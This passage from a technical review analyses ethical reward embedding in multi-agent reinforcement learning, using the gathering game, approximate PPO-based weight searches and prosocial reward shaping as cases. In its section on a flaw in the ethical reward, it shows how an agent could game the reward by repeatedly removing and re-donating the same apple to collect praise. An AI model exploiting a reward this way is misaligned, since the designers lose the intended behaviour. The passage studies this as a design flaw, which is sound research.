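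The apples sit unused because agents receive the evaluative reward for donating whenever the box has room, even if nobody needs the apples. Once both agents hold more than 10 apples, they keep donating until the box is full, and the norm forbids them from taking any out. A reserve would make sense if agents ate their apples or if poorer agents could arrive later, but neither happens here. A designer could give the 0.7 reward for donating only while some agent holds fewer than 10 apples. The formal definition allows this because the full state records every agent's count. But the agents would need to observe more than their simplified state, which omits the other agent's count.

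### A social dilemma or redistribution

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. If cooperating here means using the box as the ethical rewards intend and defecting means ignoring it, the game does not meet this condition, because the stronger agent gets 34.5 apples when both defect and at most 27.5 when both cooperate, and it survives either way.

Hughes and colleagues give a definition for larger groups that compares average payoffs. This definition isn't met either if payoffs are measured in apples held, because agents average 21.5 apples without ethical rewards, the same with the smallest box, and 13.5 with the largest. If payoffs are measured in individual rewards, the group probably does gain. An agent with fewer than 10 apples loses 1 at every step, and donations let the weaker agent escape this penalty roughly 200 steps earlier, though each donated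 apple brings a loss of 1. But an average makes most sense when the players are interchangeable, and here one agent is weaker than the other.

The game is thus better described as redistribution from an agent that has plenty to one that has too little. Agents that did not know which role they would have might well agree to this, because it raises their chance of survival from 70% to 100%. However, the agents in the experiment have fixed roles, and the stronger one donates only because the designer rewards it for donating.

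This makes the game a good test of the method in one respect. The stronger agent has no selfish reason to donate, so its donations must come from the ethical reward. But success here is weak evidence that the method would work in games like Harvest or Cleanup, where agents have to sustain a resource they all depend on, and where the benefits of restraint or cleaning come much later than the sacrifice.

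### A flaw in the ethical reward

In the earlier pharmacy example, no policy met the definition of ethical, because the praiseworthy act required violating a norm. The Ethical Gathering Game has the same problem, which the paper does not mention.

Consider an agent with more than 10 apples and a full box that its rival leaves alone. If it obeys the norm, it can earn no more praise. But it can take an apple out, which costs a normative reward of 1, and put it back at the next step, which earns 0.7. Repeating this forever gives an evaluative return of

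$$0.7\,(0.8 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^5 + \dots) \approx 1.56$$

and a normative return of about −2.78. The highest evaluative return thus requires breaking the norm, the highest normative return requires keeping it, and no policy achieves both. Taken literally, the definition leaves the game without an ethically dominant policy, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it.

The process found sensible behaviour anyway, because its lexicographic step ranks policies by the sum of the two parts. At a reward of 0.7 per donation, each forbidden apple allows one extra donation that is worth less than the penalty, so recycling apples lowers the sum. Once the reward exceeds 1.25, recycling raises it. At 2.34, taking an apple out and putting it back would have an ethical value of $-1 + 0.8 \times 2.34 \approx 0.87$, and an agent with a full box would do best to keep recycling the same apple. This contradicts the claim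 by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, that a reward of 2.34 would have produced the same ethical equilibria.

The designer can fix the definition by ranking the norm above the praise, as in the extension to several ranked values. An agent following the ethical policy then never takes from the box while holding 10 apples or more and, within that limit, earns as much praise as possible. The rest of this section uses this definition.

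### Whether the ethical policy is dominant

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that each agent has a policy that is best whatever the other does. An agent with too few apples should gather as many as it can from the ground or the box. If the box is full, an agent with enough apples should gather only from the ground; otherwise, it should donate any surplus at once.

The problem is the phrase "as many as it can", because the best way to gather depends on the rival. The three apple cells form an L, and one ordinary cell touches both ends. Suppose both agents stand on that cell, which the rules allow, and there is an apple at each end of the L but none at the corner. Suppose also that the weaker agent holds exactly 10 apples and the box has room. The weaker agent then needs one more apple before it can earn any praise.

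| | Rival goes to the upper end | Rival goes to the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent goes to the upper end | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Weaker agent goes to the lower end | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The numbers are the weaker agent's evaluative return from its next donation. If the agents choose different ends, the weaker one gathers its apple immediately and donates at the next step, for $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. If they choose the same end, it loses the tie and must walk two more cells to the other apple. It then donates at the fourth step at the earliest, for $0.7 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.36$, ignoring the small chance that another apple grows on the way. No policy is the better choice against both a rival that always goes up and one that always goes down, so none is dominant. The agents choose at the same time, so the weaker one can't wait to see where the rival is heading. Leibo and colleagues noticed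 the same difficulty in the original game, where efficient cooperation may require players to avoid moving onto the same apple.

The best time to donate can also depend on the rival, because the rival's behaviour determines how often the box has room. Suppose the box can hold only one apple, and the rival is two steps from a corner where it will take from the box at every step. If the rival sees an apple in the box before its last step, it stops for good. An agent that donates at once therefore earns 0.7 and can never donate again, because the box stays full. An agent that waits one step can donate at every second step afterwards, for a return of 1.56. No sensible rival would behave like this, but a dominant policy has to be best against every rival.

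The payoff table for a single state cannot settle the question of dominance, because it shows immediate rewards and dominance concerns returns. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also chose a state with no apples nearby, where the agents have nothing to compete for.

The lack of a dominant policy also affects the target equilibrium, which the process computed against rivals that never move. The weaker agent never loses a race for an apple to a motionless rival, so its computed policy may not suit a game in which it often loses.

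### Whether the weights are large enough

A state with an apple next to the agent also shows that the published weights are too small for a guarantee in every state. Suppose the agent has plenty of apples, the box has room, and the rival is too far away to interfere and has no use for the box. The agent can donate and then pick up the apple, or pick it up and then donate, and both orders lead to the same state after two steps.

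Donating first is more ethical because the praise comes one step earlier, which adds $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$ to the ethical return. Gathering first is better for the agent because the reward comes before the penalty, giving an individual return of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, against $-1 + 0.8 = -0.2$ for donating first. The agent donates first only if the ethical weight exceeds the individual gain from gathering first divided by the ethical loss, $0.4/0.14 \approx 2.86$. All three weights that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used are lower than this, and at 2.6 the agent still picks up the apple first.

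If the rival is about to take the apple and the box has room for only one more apple, an agent that donates first loses the apple altogether. Its gain from gathering first rises to 1.2, and the weight it needs is about 8.6.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not report which states their computation covered. As in the delivery robot example in the previous section, a weight that is sufficient from the starting state can be too small for states an agent reaches later. The simplified state may have distorted the result further. In this game the error does little harm, because the agent donates a step or two late and the box still fills. That may be why the results look so good at weights that do not meet the formal requirement.

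### Agents that handle both objectives themselves

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also kept the two rewards separate and trained agents with a lexicographic version of Q-learning, which ranks one objective above the other. They ran this comparison on the game with a box of five apples.

When both agents put the ethical objective first, both always survived and the box filled, as in the ethical environment. The stronger agent finished with about 5 fewer apples than the 21.4 it had in that environment, so the agents behaved ethically but met their own goals less well. When both agents put their individual objective first, neither used the box and only the stronger one survived, as happened without ethical rewards.

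Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues attribute the missing apples to the lexicographic algorithm, which was designed for one agent and has no guarantee of finding an equilibrium with two. But the same is true of ordinary Q-learning, which they used in the ethical environments. Two other explanations seem at least as likely. First, a lexicographic learner takes its own interests into account only when it estimates that two actions are equally ethical, and noise in the estimates can hide such ties. Second, it should donate before picking up a nearby apple, and some of those apples would then go to the rival. The agents in the ethical environment have no incentive to donate first at a weight of 2.6. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

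The second result supports the earlier case for changing the environment, since the two pairs of agents differed only in the order of priorities their owner had set. The experiment did not include an agent whose owner ignores the merged reward and trains it on apples alone.

### What remains if the equilibrium is only a Nash equilibrium

Without a dominant policy, the most one can hope for is a Nash equilibrium, the weaker goal that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues later adopted. It fits the gathering game better, but an agent can no longer ignore the others while learning, because its best route to an apple changes as they change theirs. Its policy may also stop being the best one if a rival departs from the equilibrium.

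Much of the ethical behaviour nevertheless depends little on the rival. With praise at 0.7, a rich agent that takes an apple from the box loses more than it can win back by donating it again, whatever the weight. Against any rival that does not react oddly to the box, a rich agent with no apple in reach does best to donate once the weight exceeds about 1.43. The agents need to know about each other mostly to choose which apple to walk to. This may explain why independent learners settled on ethical behaviour in all three versions, even though the theorem that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite does not cover the game.

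There is also a guarantee that needs no dominance. In any Nash equilibrium of the single-reward game, an agent cannot gain by switching to the policy with the highest ethical return against the others. The switch would raise its merged return by $w$ times its ethical shortfall and lower it by, at most, the whole range of its individual return. Therefore

$$\text{ethical shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{\text{range of the individual return}}{w}$$

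In this game the individual reward at each step lies between −2 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.8 the return lies between −10 and 5, and the shortfall is at most $15/w$. At a weight of 2.6, this bound is 5.8, which rules out very little, since the discounted praise for donating at every step forever totals only 3.5. At a weight of 150, the bound is 0.1, a seventh of the praise for one donation.

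The bound covers every equilibrium, including those in which agents randomise, and makes no assumption about dominant policies. However, it measures an agent's ethics only relative to what the others do, and requires a weight more than fifty times the largest one in the experiment. With weights that large, small errors in an agent's ethical estimates could outweigh its incentive to gather apples.

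## Approximate methods for larger games

The exact process computes a return for every state of the game, and the number of states grows quickly with the size of the map and the number of agents. Even the simplified two-agent gathering game has 18,432 states. A version with five agents on the original Gathering map, which is 16 by 32 cells, has more than $10^{64}$ states, too many for any computer to list. Mayoral-Macau notes that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had to shrink the map to 3 by 4 cells for this reason.

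The exact process also requires that each agent sees the whole state, that its learning algorithm provably finds a best response, and that its best policy doesn't depend on the other agents. A 2024 workshop paper and a 2025 conference paper, both by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, drop all three requirements and train neural networks. A network takes in what an agent observes and outputs a probability for each action, and it can generalise to states the agent has never encountered. Both papers use a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly makes small changes to the network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely.

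PPO is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a general game. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, the published version of the 2024 method, that the resulting environment is not theoretically guaranteed to produce ethical behaviour and that the computed weight only approximates the smallest sufficient one.

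### Approximate equilibria and partial observation

The 2024 paper expresses the loss of exactness with a tolerance. A joint policy $\pi_*$ is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching alone:

$$V^i_{\langle \pi^i_*,\,\pi^{-i}_*\rangle}(s) \;\ge\; V^i_{\langle \pi^i,\,\pi^{-i}_*\rangle}(s) - \epsilon \quad\text{for every agent } i, \text{ policy } \pi^i \text{ and state } s$$

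How strict a given $\epsilon$ is depends on the size of the rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2, so mutual cooperation is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium at $\epsilon = 2$ even without any ethical reward. Neither paper estimates $\epsilon$ for the policies it trains. One could freeze four of the five agents and train the fifth against them, since its gain is a lower bound on $\epsilon$.

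In an $\epsilon$-best-ethical equilibrium, each agent's ethical return must be within $\epsilon$ of the best it could get, and its individual return must be within $\epsilon$ of the best that any approximately ethical policy could get. This definition is meant to relax the exact one, but it can exclude the exact solution. Suppose an agent chooses between one act with an ethical return of 1 and an individual return of 0, and another with an ethical return of 0.95 and an individual return of 10. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ both acts count as approximately ethical, so only the second meets the condition on individual returns, and the best-ethical act is excluded. Comparing individual returns only among exactly ethical policies would avoid this.

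The agents also see less of the environment. In a partially observable Markov game, each agent receives an observation that depends on the state and all agents' last actions, and its policy can use only what it has observed. In the 2024 experiments, an agent sees the 9 by 9 cells around it, about a sixth of the larger map. The best achievable ethical return is then the best that an agent with this view can achieve, so an agent does nothing wrong by failing to help someone it could not have known about.

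Both papers also define an ethical equilibrium by the sum $r_N + r_E$ instead of by each part separately. Under this definition, games like the pharmacy example have an ethical policy, but that policy depends on the numbers the designer chooses.

### The 2024 method

The 2024 method finds the weight by comparing trained policies:

1. Train all the agents at an ethical weight of 10, which the designer takes to be large enough for ethics to come first. The result is the reference policy.
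2. Train them again at a weight of 0.
3. For each agent, compute the weight at which the two policies have the same merged return.
4. Take the largest of these weights, add a small amount, and train again. Stop if the agents' returns match those of the reference policy. Otherwise go back to step 3 with the newest policy.

As in the exact process, a policy's merged return is a straight line in the weight, so step 3 looks for the point where two lines cross. If the reference policy has returns $V_0^{r}$ and $V_e^{r}$ and the other policy has $V_0$ and $V_e$, the lines cross at

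$$w = \frac{V_0 - V_0^{r}}{V_e^{r} - V_e}$$

The large game has five agents, who need 15 apples each to survive, and a donation box that holds 10. Agents 3 and 5 are efficient and always succeed in picking up an apple. The other three often fail, and the apple is then lost. Only the efficient agents have much to give up:

| | Individual and ethical return at weight 10 | Individual and ethical return at weight 0 | Lines cross at |
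|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 | −137.98, 20.92 | −92.82, −0.53 | 2.11 |
| Agent 5 | −164.65, 15.33 | −125.33, −0.28 | 2.52 |

For agent 5, the calculation is $(164.65 - 125.33)/(15.33 + 0.28) = 39.32/15.61 \approx 2.52$. This is the largest crossing point, and Mayoral Macau and colleagues rounded it up to a weight of 2.6. The three inefficient agents already prefer the reference policy because the donations they receive give them higher individual returns.

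At a weight of 2.6, the agents behaved almost exactly as they had at 10. All five survived in every one of 1,000 simulations, the box was full at the end of 95% of them, and no agent broke the norm against taking apples it didn't need. At a weight of 0, at least one agent died in every simulation. Every agent's individual return was higher at 2.6 than at 10, with agent 5's rising from −164.65 to −138.02. This fits the argument for small weights, although each result seems to come from a single training run. In a smaller game with three agents, the same procedure gave a weight of 2.8, and all three always survived.

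The crossing rule is less reliable than these results suggest, because it compares policies with different partners. Agent 5's return at weight 0 comes from a game in which everyone is selfish, and its reference return from a game in which everyone is ethical. But whether the ethical policies form an equilibrium depends on what agent 5 would earn by being selfish while the others remain ethical. In the prisoner's dilemma, with an ethical reward of 1 for cooperating, mutual defection returns (1, 0) and mutual cooperation returns (3, 1). The lines cross at a weight of −2, although cooperation needs a weight of 2. The formula gives the right answer only once the weight passes 1 and one player cooperates while the other defects. Until then, the procedure has to raise the weight by its small increment, with a new training run each time.

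The rule probably worked in the gathering game because an efficient agent gathers well on its own, so its gain from selfishness depends little on the other agents.

### The 2025 method

The 2025 method no longer relies on a guess that 10 is large enough to produce an ethical reference policy, and it searches for the weight without using crossing lines.

For the reference policy, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues adapted a single-agent algorithm from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. That algorithm improves the individual objective $K_0$ only as far as the ethical objective $K_e$ stays near the level $k_e$ it has already reached:

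$$\text{maximise } K_0(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad K_e(\theta) \ge k_e - \tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\tau$ is a small tolerance that shrinks during training. To enforce the constraint, the algorithm adds $\lambda\,(K_e - k_e + \tau)$ to the objective. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises whenever the ethical objective is below the permitted level and otherwise falls, but never below zero. The network therefore learns from a weighted sum of the two objectives, and the weight adjusts until the ethical objective has priority.

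The multi-agent version, MALPPO, adds a shared critic, a second network that estimates returns during training from all the agents' observations. Each agent still acts only on its own observations. The single-agent algorithm provably converges under certain conditions on the learning rates, but MALPPO has no convergence proof.

The search then looks for the smallest weight whose trained policy is about as ethical as the reference policy. To test a weight, the designer trains the agents on the merged reward, again with a shared critic, and accepts the weight if

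$$\left|\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(V^i_e - V^{i,r}_e\right)\right| < \tau$$

where $V^i_e$ is agent $i$'s ethical return, $V^{i,r}_e$ is its ethical return under the reference policy, and $\tau$ is now a tolerance on returns. In the experiments it was 4.

The search starts with the interval from 0 to 10 and tests its midpoint, 5. If 5 passes, the interval becomes 0 to 5, and if it fails, 5 to 10. Each test halves the interval that contains the answer, and the search stops when the interval is no wider than 0.2, which takes six tests. *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a workshop version of the paper by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, gives the full algorithm, which returns the upper end of the last interval.

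The policies found along the way belong to what Mayoral-Macau and colleagues call the Nash convex hull, the set of all joint policies that are Nash equilibria at some choice of weights:

$$\text{NCH} = \{\pi : \pi \text{ is a Nash equilibrium of the game with weights } \vec{w}, \text{ for some } \vec{w}\}$$

For a single agent, this set is the ordinary convex hull. With several agents, the set is less orderly because one weight can have several equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma it contains all four outcomes, since each is an equilibrium at some weight. It resembles the set of Pareto-Nash equilibria, but that set allows each agent to have its own weights. The search finds only a few of its members.

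### Results with five agents

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested the method on two versions of the gathering game, each with five agents, a season of 500 steps, a box that holds 15 apples and a survival threshold of 40. An efficient agent has an 85% chance of picking up an apple, and an inefficient one has a 15% chance. The "minority" game has two efficient agents and the "majority" game has four.

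Once they had a weight for each game, they trained new agents in the resulting environment with independent PPO, in which each agent learns alone, without a shared critic. This is closer to what would happen if outsiders brought their own agents. They then ran the learned policies 2,000 times. The totals below are sums of the returns they report for each agent.

| | Minority game | Majority game |
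|---|---|---|
| Ethical weight | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| All five survive: no ethical rewards | 10% | 66% |
| All five survive: reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| All five survive: ethical environment | 100% | 98% |
| Total ethical return: reference policy | 40.18 | 29.05 |
| Total ethical return: ethical environment | 37.77 | 29.25 |
| Total individual return: reference policy | 29.08 | 67.17 |
| Total individual return: ethical environment | 23.98 | 60.40 |

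The ethical rewards work in both games. The efficient agents learned to donate their surplus, and agents took apples from the box only when they needed them. The weights are also plausible, because donating an apple increases an agent's total reward only above a weight of about 1.43, and both searches rejected 1.25 and chose a higher weight.

In the majority game, the only inefficient agent survived in 66% of runs without ethical rewards. This contradicts the paper's description of both games as ones in which inefficient agents cannot survive without help, and it makes the minority game the more convincing test.

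The method requires a lot of training. Each game took one run for the reference policy and six for the search. The paper gives a total of 420 million steps, which matches the six search runs alone at an average of 70 million each. Adding the 80 million steps it reports for the reference policy brings the total to 500 million. The 2024 method needed three runs of 40 million steps for its large game, though that game had different settings.

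### What the test leaves out

The test compares only ethical returns, so it doesn't measure the effect on the agents' own goals. In the majority game, the inefficient agent's individual return fell by 10.17, from −7.93 under the reference policy to −18.10 in the ethical environment, while the four efficient agents gained a combined 3.40.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents learned to gather faster, which left fewer apples for the inefficient agent. They write that the learned policies achieve better individual returns than the reference policy. This is true of the efficient agents on average, but all four inefficient agents across the two games had lower returns, and so did each group as a whole. The inefficient agent in the majority game still survived in nearly every run, but it probably reached safety later. The ethical reward doesn't reflect this delay because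 it depends on donations, not on how soon they help anyone.

Adding up the agents' differences before taking the absolute value lets one agent's shortfall cancel another's surplus, even for ethical returns. An efficient agent in the majority game earns about 7 in ethical return. If it stopped donating, the weight would still pass as long as the other three each earned about 1 more. That could easily happen, because one agent's donations leave less room in the box for the others'.

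A stricter test would give each agent its own tolerance. If the tolerance of 4 were split equally, at 0.8 each, the final policies would fail in both games, because the inefficient agents fall short by 0.83 in the majority game and by 0.92 to 1.16 in the minority game. These agents didn't necessarily behave badly, since an agent that takes longer to reach 40 apples has less time to donate. But the agents did learn a different equilibrium from the reference policy, and it passes the summed test even though it is worse for the weakest agents.

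### Whether a larger weight always works

Binary search is valid only if every weight above a sufficient one also suffices. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume this, and also that a sufficient weight exists. Both assumptions can be proved, without requiring dominant policies, for an exact best-ethical equilibrium in a finite game where agents see the whole state. With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so a finite weight exists by the 2021 theorem. Raising the weight only increases the penalty for each ethical loss, so a policy change that didn't benefit an agent at the lower weight still doesn't.

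This proof covers whether the reference policy remains an equilibrium, while the test measures which equilibrium the agents reach when they train from scratch. That equilibrium can get worse as the weight rises.

Suppose two agents find an injured walker, and each can either help carry a stretcher or give first aid. Carrying gives an agent an ethical reward of 2 if the other also carries and 0 otherwise, while first aid gives 1.5 whatever the other does. Carrying also takes an agent towards its own destination, for an individual reward of 1. Both carrying is an ethical equilibrium, and so is both giving first aid, though the second is ethically worse. If each agent starts out expecting the other to choose either action with equal probability, its expected reward is $1 + w$ for carrying and $1.5w$ for first aid, where $w$ is the weight on the ethical reward. The agents therefore settle on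 carrying when $w$ is below 2 and on first aid when it is above 2.

A lexicographic learner that starts from the same expectations puts ethics first. It expects an ethical return of 1 from carrying and 1.5 from first aid, so the reference policy is first aid, with a total ethical return of 3. With a tolerance of 0.5, the search accepts weights of 5 and 2.5, then rejects 1.25 because both agents carry and their total of 4 differs from 3 by more than the tolerance. It ends at a weight of 2.03. In the resulting environment the agents give first aid, although any smaller weight, even 0, would have led them to do better. Part of the problem is that the test uses an absolute value, so it can reject policies that are more ethical than the reference.

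If the designer had chosen carrying as the reference policy, the search would have failed differently. It would have rejected 5 and every higher weight it tried, then returned the upper limit of 10, which the algorithm never tests.

The gathering experiments showed no such reversals, but the search was unlikely to find one because after each test it discards the half of the interval where one would appear. In both games the weights of 5 and 2.5 passed, and the larger weights brought slightly more ethical return but less individual return.

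The stretcher example also shows a drawback of aiming for a Nash equilibrium instead of a dominant one, since the outcome then depends on what the agents expect of each other. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want their environments to work for any learning algorithm, but the evidence so far comes from two forms of PPO, and all five agents in each experiment used the same form. A harder test would mix agents with different algorithms, or put a new agent among four that had already learned.

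### Cheaper searches and new games

The search takes most of the computing time, so the same researchers have tried to do without it. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) report that the search takes 85.71% of the total, or six of seven training runs. A lexicographic learner already uses a weighted sum that adjusts during training, so they propose that the designer take the final weight from that sum instead of searching for it.

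They tried this on one agent, a simulated car that should reach its destination quickly but put safety first. The lexicographic learner avoided crashes and reached the destination in 98.7% of episodes, and its final weight on safety was about 5.7 in all three training runs. A new agent trained with that fixed weight never crashed, but it drove at about 7.5 km/h and never reached its destination. The researchers attribute this to the safety reward, which gives up to 0.625 per step for keeping to the centre of the right-hand lane but subtracts only 0.35 for driving at 10 km/h. The same weight worked better on a different road, where a new agent reached its destination in 98% of episodes but ignored the rule about keeping right.

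The final weight of a lexicographic learner therefore cannot safely replace the search. That weight balances the two objectives for an agent that has already learned to drive, and a new agent can find a different way to earn the reward. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues suggest that the weight could serve as the upper limit of the search, but this would shorten the search only slightly, because lowering the limit from 10 to 5.7 removes one of six tests.

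All the multi-agent evidence still comes from versions of the gathering game. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that researchers will first have to build more multi-agent environments with ethical objectives, and they suggest an ethical version of Cleanup. That would be a harder test because its agents have to give up gathering time for a later benefit. No such game seems to have appeared yet. As of November, Mayoral-Macau's publication page at IIIA-CSIC, the group's institute in Barcelona, listed no new multi-agent paper on the method for 2026. The group's 2026 journal article on ranked values, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, concerns a single agent.

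## Comparison with prosocial reward shaping in social dilemmas

The methods described so far add a moral reward written by a designer. Research on social dilemmas more often makes each agent's reward depend on how the other agents fare, a technique called prosocial reward shaping. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues contrast their method with three studies of this kind and claim one advantage, that their agents can learn ethical behaviour independently of each other. Whether this claim is right depends on how prosocial rewards change a game.

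### Two meanings of reward shaping

In its narrower sense, reward shaping gives an agent hints that speed up learning without changing what it should learn. The standard form is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ then adds to the agent's reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

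Over an endless game these additions cancel, apart from one term:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based reward shaping changes an agent's return from a given starting state by the same amount whatever that agent or the others do, so it leaves best responses, dominant policies and Nash equilibria unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the single-agent version of this result in 1999, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it to games in 2011.

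Suppose a designer tries to encourage cooperation this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma = 0.9$. The state records the last round. The state after mutual cooperation has a potential of 10, and every other state has a potential of 0. The first round of mutual cooperation adds $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ to each player's reward. If the players keep cooperating, every later round adds $9 - 10 = -1$, for a discounted total of −9, which cancels the bonus. If they stop, they lose 10 in the next round, which discounts to 9 and also cancels the bonus.

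Potential-based shaping can affect which of several equilibria the agents reach. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, list it as one way to steer learners towards a preferred equilibrium. Such shaping might help in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but it can't create a cooperative equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

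In its broader sense, reward shaping covers any reward added to the game's original rewards. Ethical and prosocial rewards are both examples, and designers usually add them to change the equilibria.

### Adding the other player's payoff

The simplest prosocial reward adds $a$ times the other player's payoff to an agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, one player's reward becomes:

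| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 + 3a$ | $5a$ |
| Defect | $5$ | $1 + a$ |

Cooperating is better against a defector when $5a > 1 + a$, which means $a > 1/4$, and against a cooperator when $3 + 3a > 5$, which means $a > 2/3$. Below 1/4 both players defect, above 2/3 both cooperate, and in between one cooperates and the other defects. The ethical weight produced the same three regions, with boundaries at 1 and 2.

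In both sets, each boundary is the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating, divided by the resulting gain in the added reward. An agent that cooperates with a defector gives up 1 and raises the other's payoff by 4. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and raises the other's payoff by 3. The ethical reward in the earlier example was 1 in both cases. A prosocial reward is larger where cooperating helps more, and the designer doesn't have to set its size case by case.

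Peysakhovich and Lerer use a version in which the two weights add up to 1:

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)\,R_i + \alpha\,R_j$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the agent is selfish, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it values both payoffs equally. Dividing the reward by $1 - \alpha$ gives the first version with $a = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so the boundaries in the prisoner's dilemma are $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$.

Their main theorem concerns Stag Hunt. They assume that each player starts with a belief about how likely the other is to cooperate, plays its best response, and updates the belief after seeing what the other did. They prove that the set of starting beliefs that lead to mutual cooperation grows as either player becomes more prosocial. Beyond some level of $\alpha$, one prosocial player is enough to bring both to cooperate.

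With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player cooperates if it thinks the other will do so with probability above $(1 - 3\alpha)/2$. This threshold is one half for a selfish player and zero at $\alpha = 1/3$, so a player with a higher $\alpha$ always cooperates. Its selfish partner observes this and cooperates too, because cooperating then earns 4 and defecting earns 3. The prosocial player therefore also gets 4, instead of the 1 it would get if both defected.

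Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments used a Stag Hunt in which mutual cooperation pays 2 and defecting always pays 1. They varied the payoff for cooperating alone and compared selfish players with prosocial players at $\alpha = 0.5$. One prosocial player is enough for mutual cooperation only at $\alpha = 1$, because a defector earns 1 whatever the other player does. A player at 0.5 is therefore more likely to cooperate than a selfish one, but not certain to. If cooperating alone pays −1, for example, it prefers to cooperate when it expects the other to do so with probability above 1/3, compared with 2/3 for a selfish player. Consistent with this, pairs with one prosocial learner did not always reach mutual cooperation, but they did so more often than selfish pairs and almost as often as pairs with two prosocial learners.

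Changing the outcome was harder in larger groups. When five agents were linked in a star, making the central agent prosocial could change the outcome for the whole group. But in a game where the lowest effort by any player determines the success of a joint project, even several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a lone prosocial agent with $a$ above 2/3 always cooperates, its selfish partner always defects, and the prosocial agent earns 0 in every round. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) raise the general objection that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt prosocial rewards.

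### Inequity aversion and social value orientation

Other prosocial rewards depend on how an agent's payoff compares with the others'. Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike earning more:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{e}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(r_j - r_i,\, 0) - \frac{g}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(r_i - r_j,\, 0)$$

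Here $n$ is the number of agents, $e$ measures aversion to being behind (roughly, envy), and $g$ measures aversion to being ahead (guilt). In games with many steps, the formula compares running averages of recent rewards, because agents rarely pick up apples at the same moment.

With inequity aversion, a player that defects against a cooperator in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma gets $5 - 5g$, so it prefers to cooperate once $g$ exceeds 0.4. A player that cooperates with a defector gets $-5e$. If it defects instead, it still gets 1 because the two payoffs are equal, so defecting is always better against a defector, whatever the values of $e$ and $g$. When $g$ exceeds 0.4, the game therefore becomes a kind of Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but mutual defection remains one too.

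Envy can only do harm in this small game, but in games where agents can punish each other, it gives them a motive to punish. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, even a few envious agents brought about cooperation by punishing defectors promptly. Guilt worked without punishment, but only if enough agents had it. Guilt was especially effective in public goods games such as Cleanup, and envy in commons games such as Harvest. In groups of five guilty agents playing Cleanup, two came to clean consistently, and the group's total return was large.

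Timing explains much of this. An agent that neglects the aquifer suffers much later, when apples stop growing, and a learning algorithm struggles to connect the two. Guilt penalizes the agent while it is still gathering more than its share. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. An ethical reward for cleaning would have the same advantage, since the agent would receive it while cleaning.

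Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes how a person prefers to divide payoffs between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues turned it into a reward in 2020. They express a division as an angle $\theta$, whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° the division is equal, and at 90° the others get everything. The agent's reward falls as the actual angle departs from its preferred one, $\theta^*$:

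$$u_i = r_i - k\,|\theta^* - \theta|$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that prefers 45° behaves much like an inequity-averse one. The agent that prefers 45° cooperates with a cooperator if $45k$ exceeds 2, but it always defects against a defector, because mutual defection also divides the reward equally. An agent that prefers 90° cooperates with a defector once $45k$ exceeds 1 and with a cooperator once it exceeds 2. These thresholds are the same as those for the ethical weight.

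Willis and colleagues report that McKee's team trained some groups whose members all had the same preference and others with mixed preferences, and found some evidence that the mixed groups had more equal payoffs. An ethical environment has no such mix, because the same moral reward and weight apply to every agent.

### The smallest sufficient concern for others

Ethical embedding involves finding the smallest weight that makes it in agents' interest to behave ethically. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) define a similar minimum weight for concern for others. They add $\alpha$ times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some outcome with the highest total payoff is a pure Nash equilibrium.

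They prove that the level depends on a ratio they call the appeal factor. For a player who considers deviating from the best outcome, it is

$$\frac{\text{the player's own gain}}{\text{the loss in total payoff}}$$

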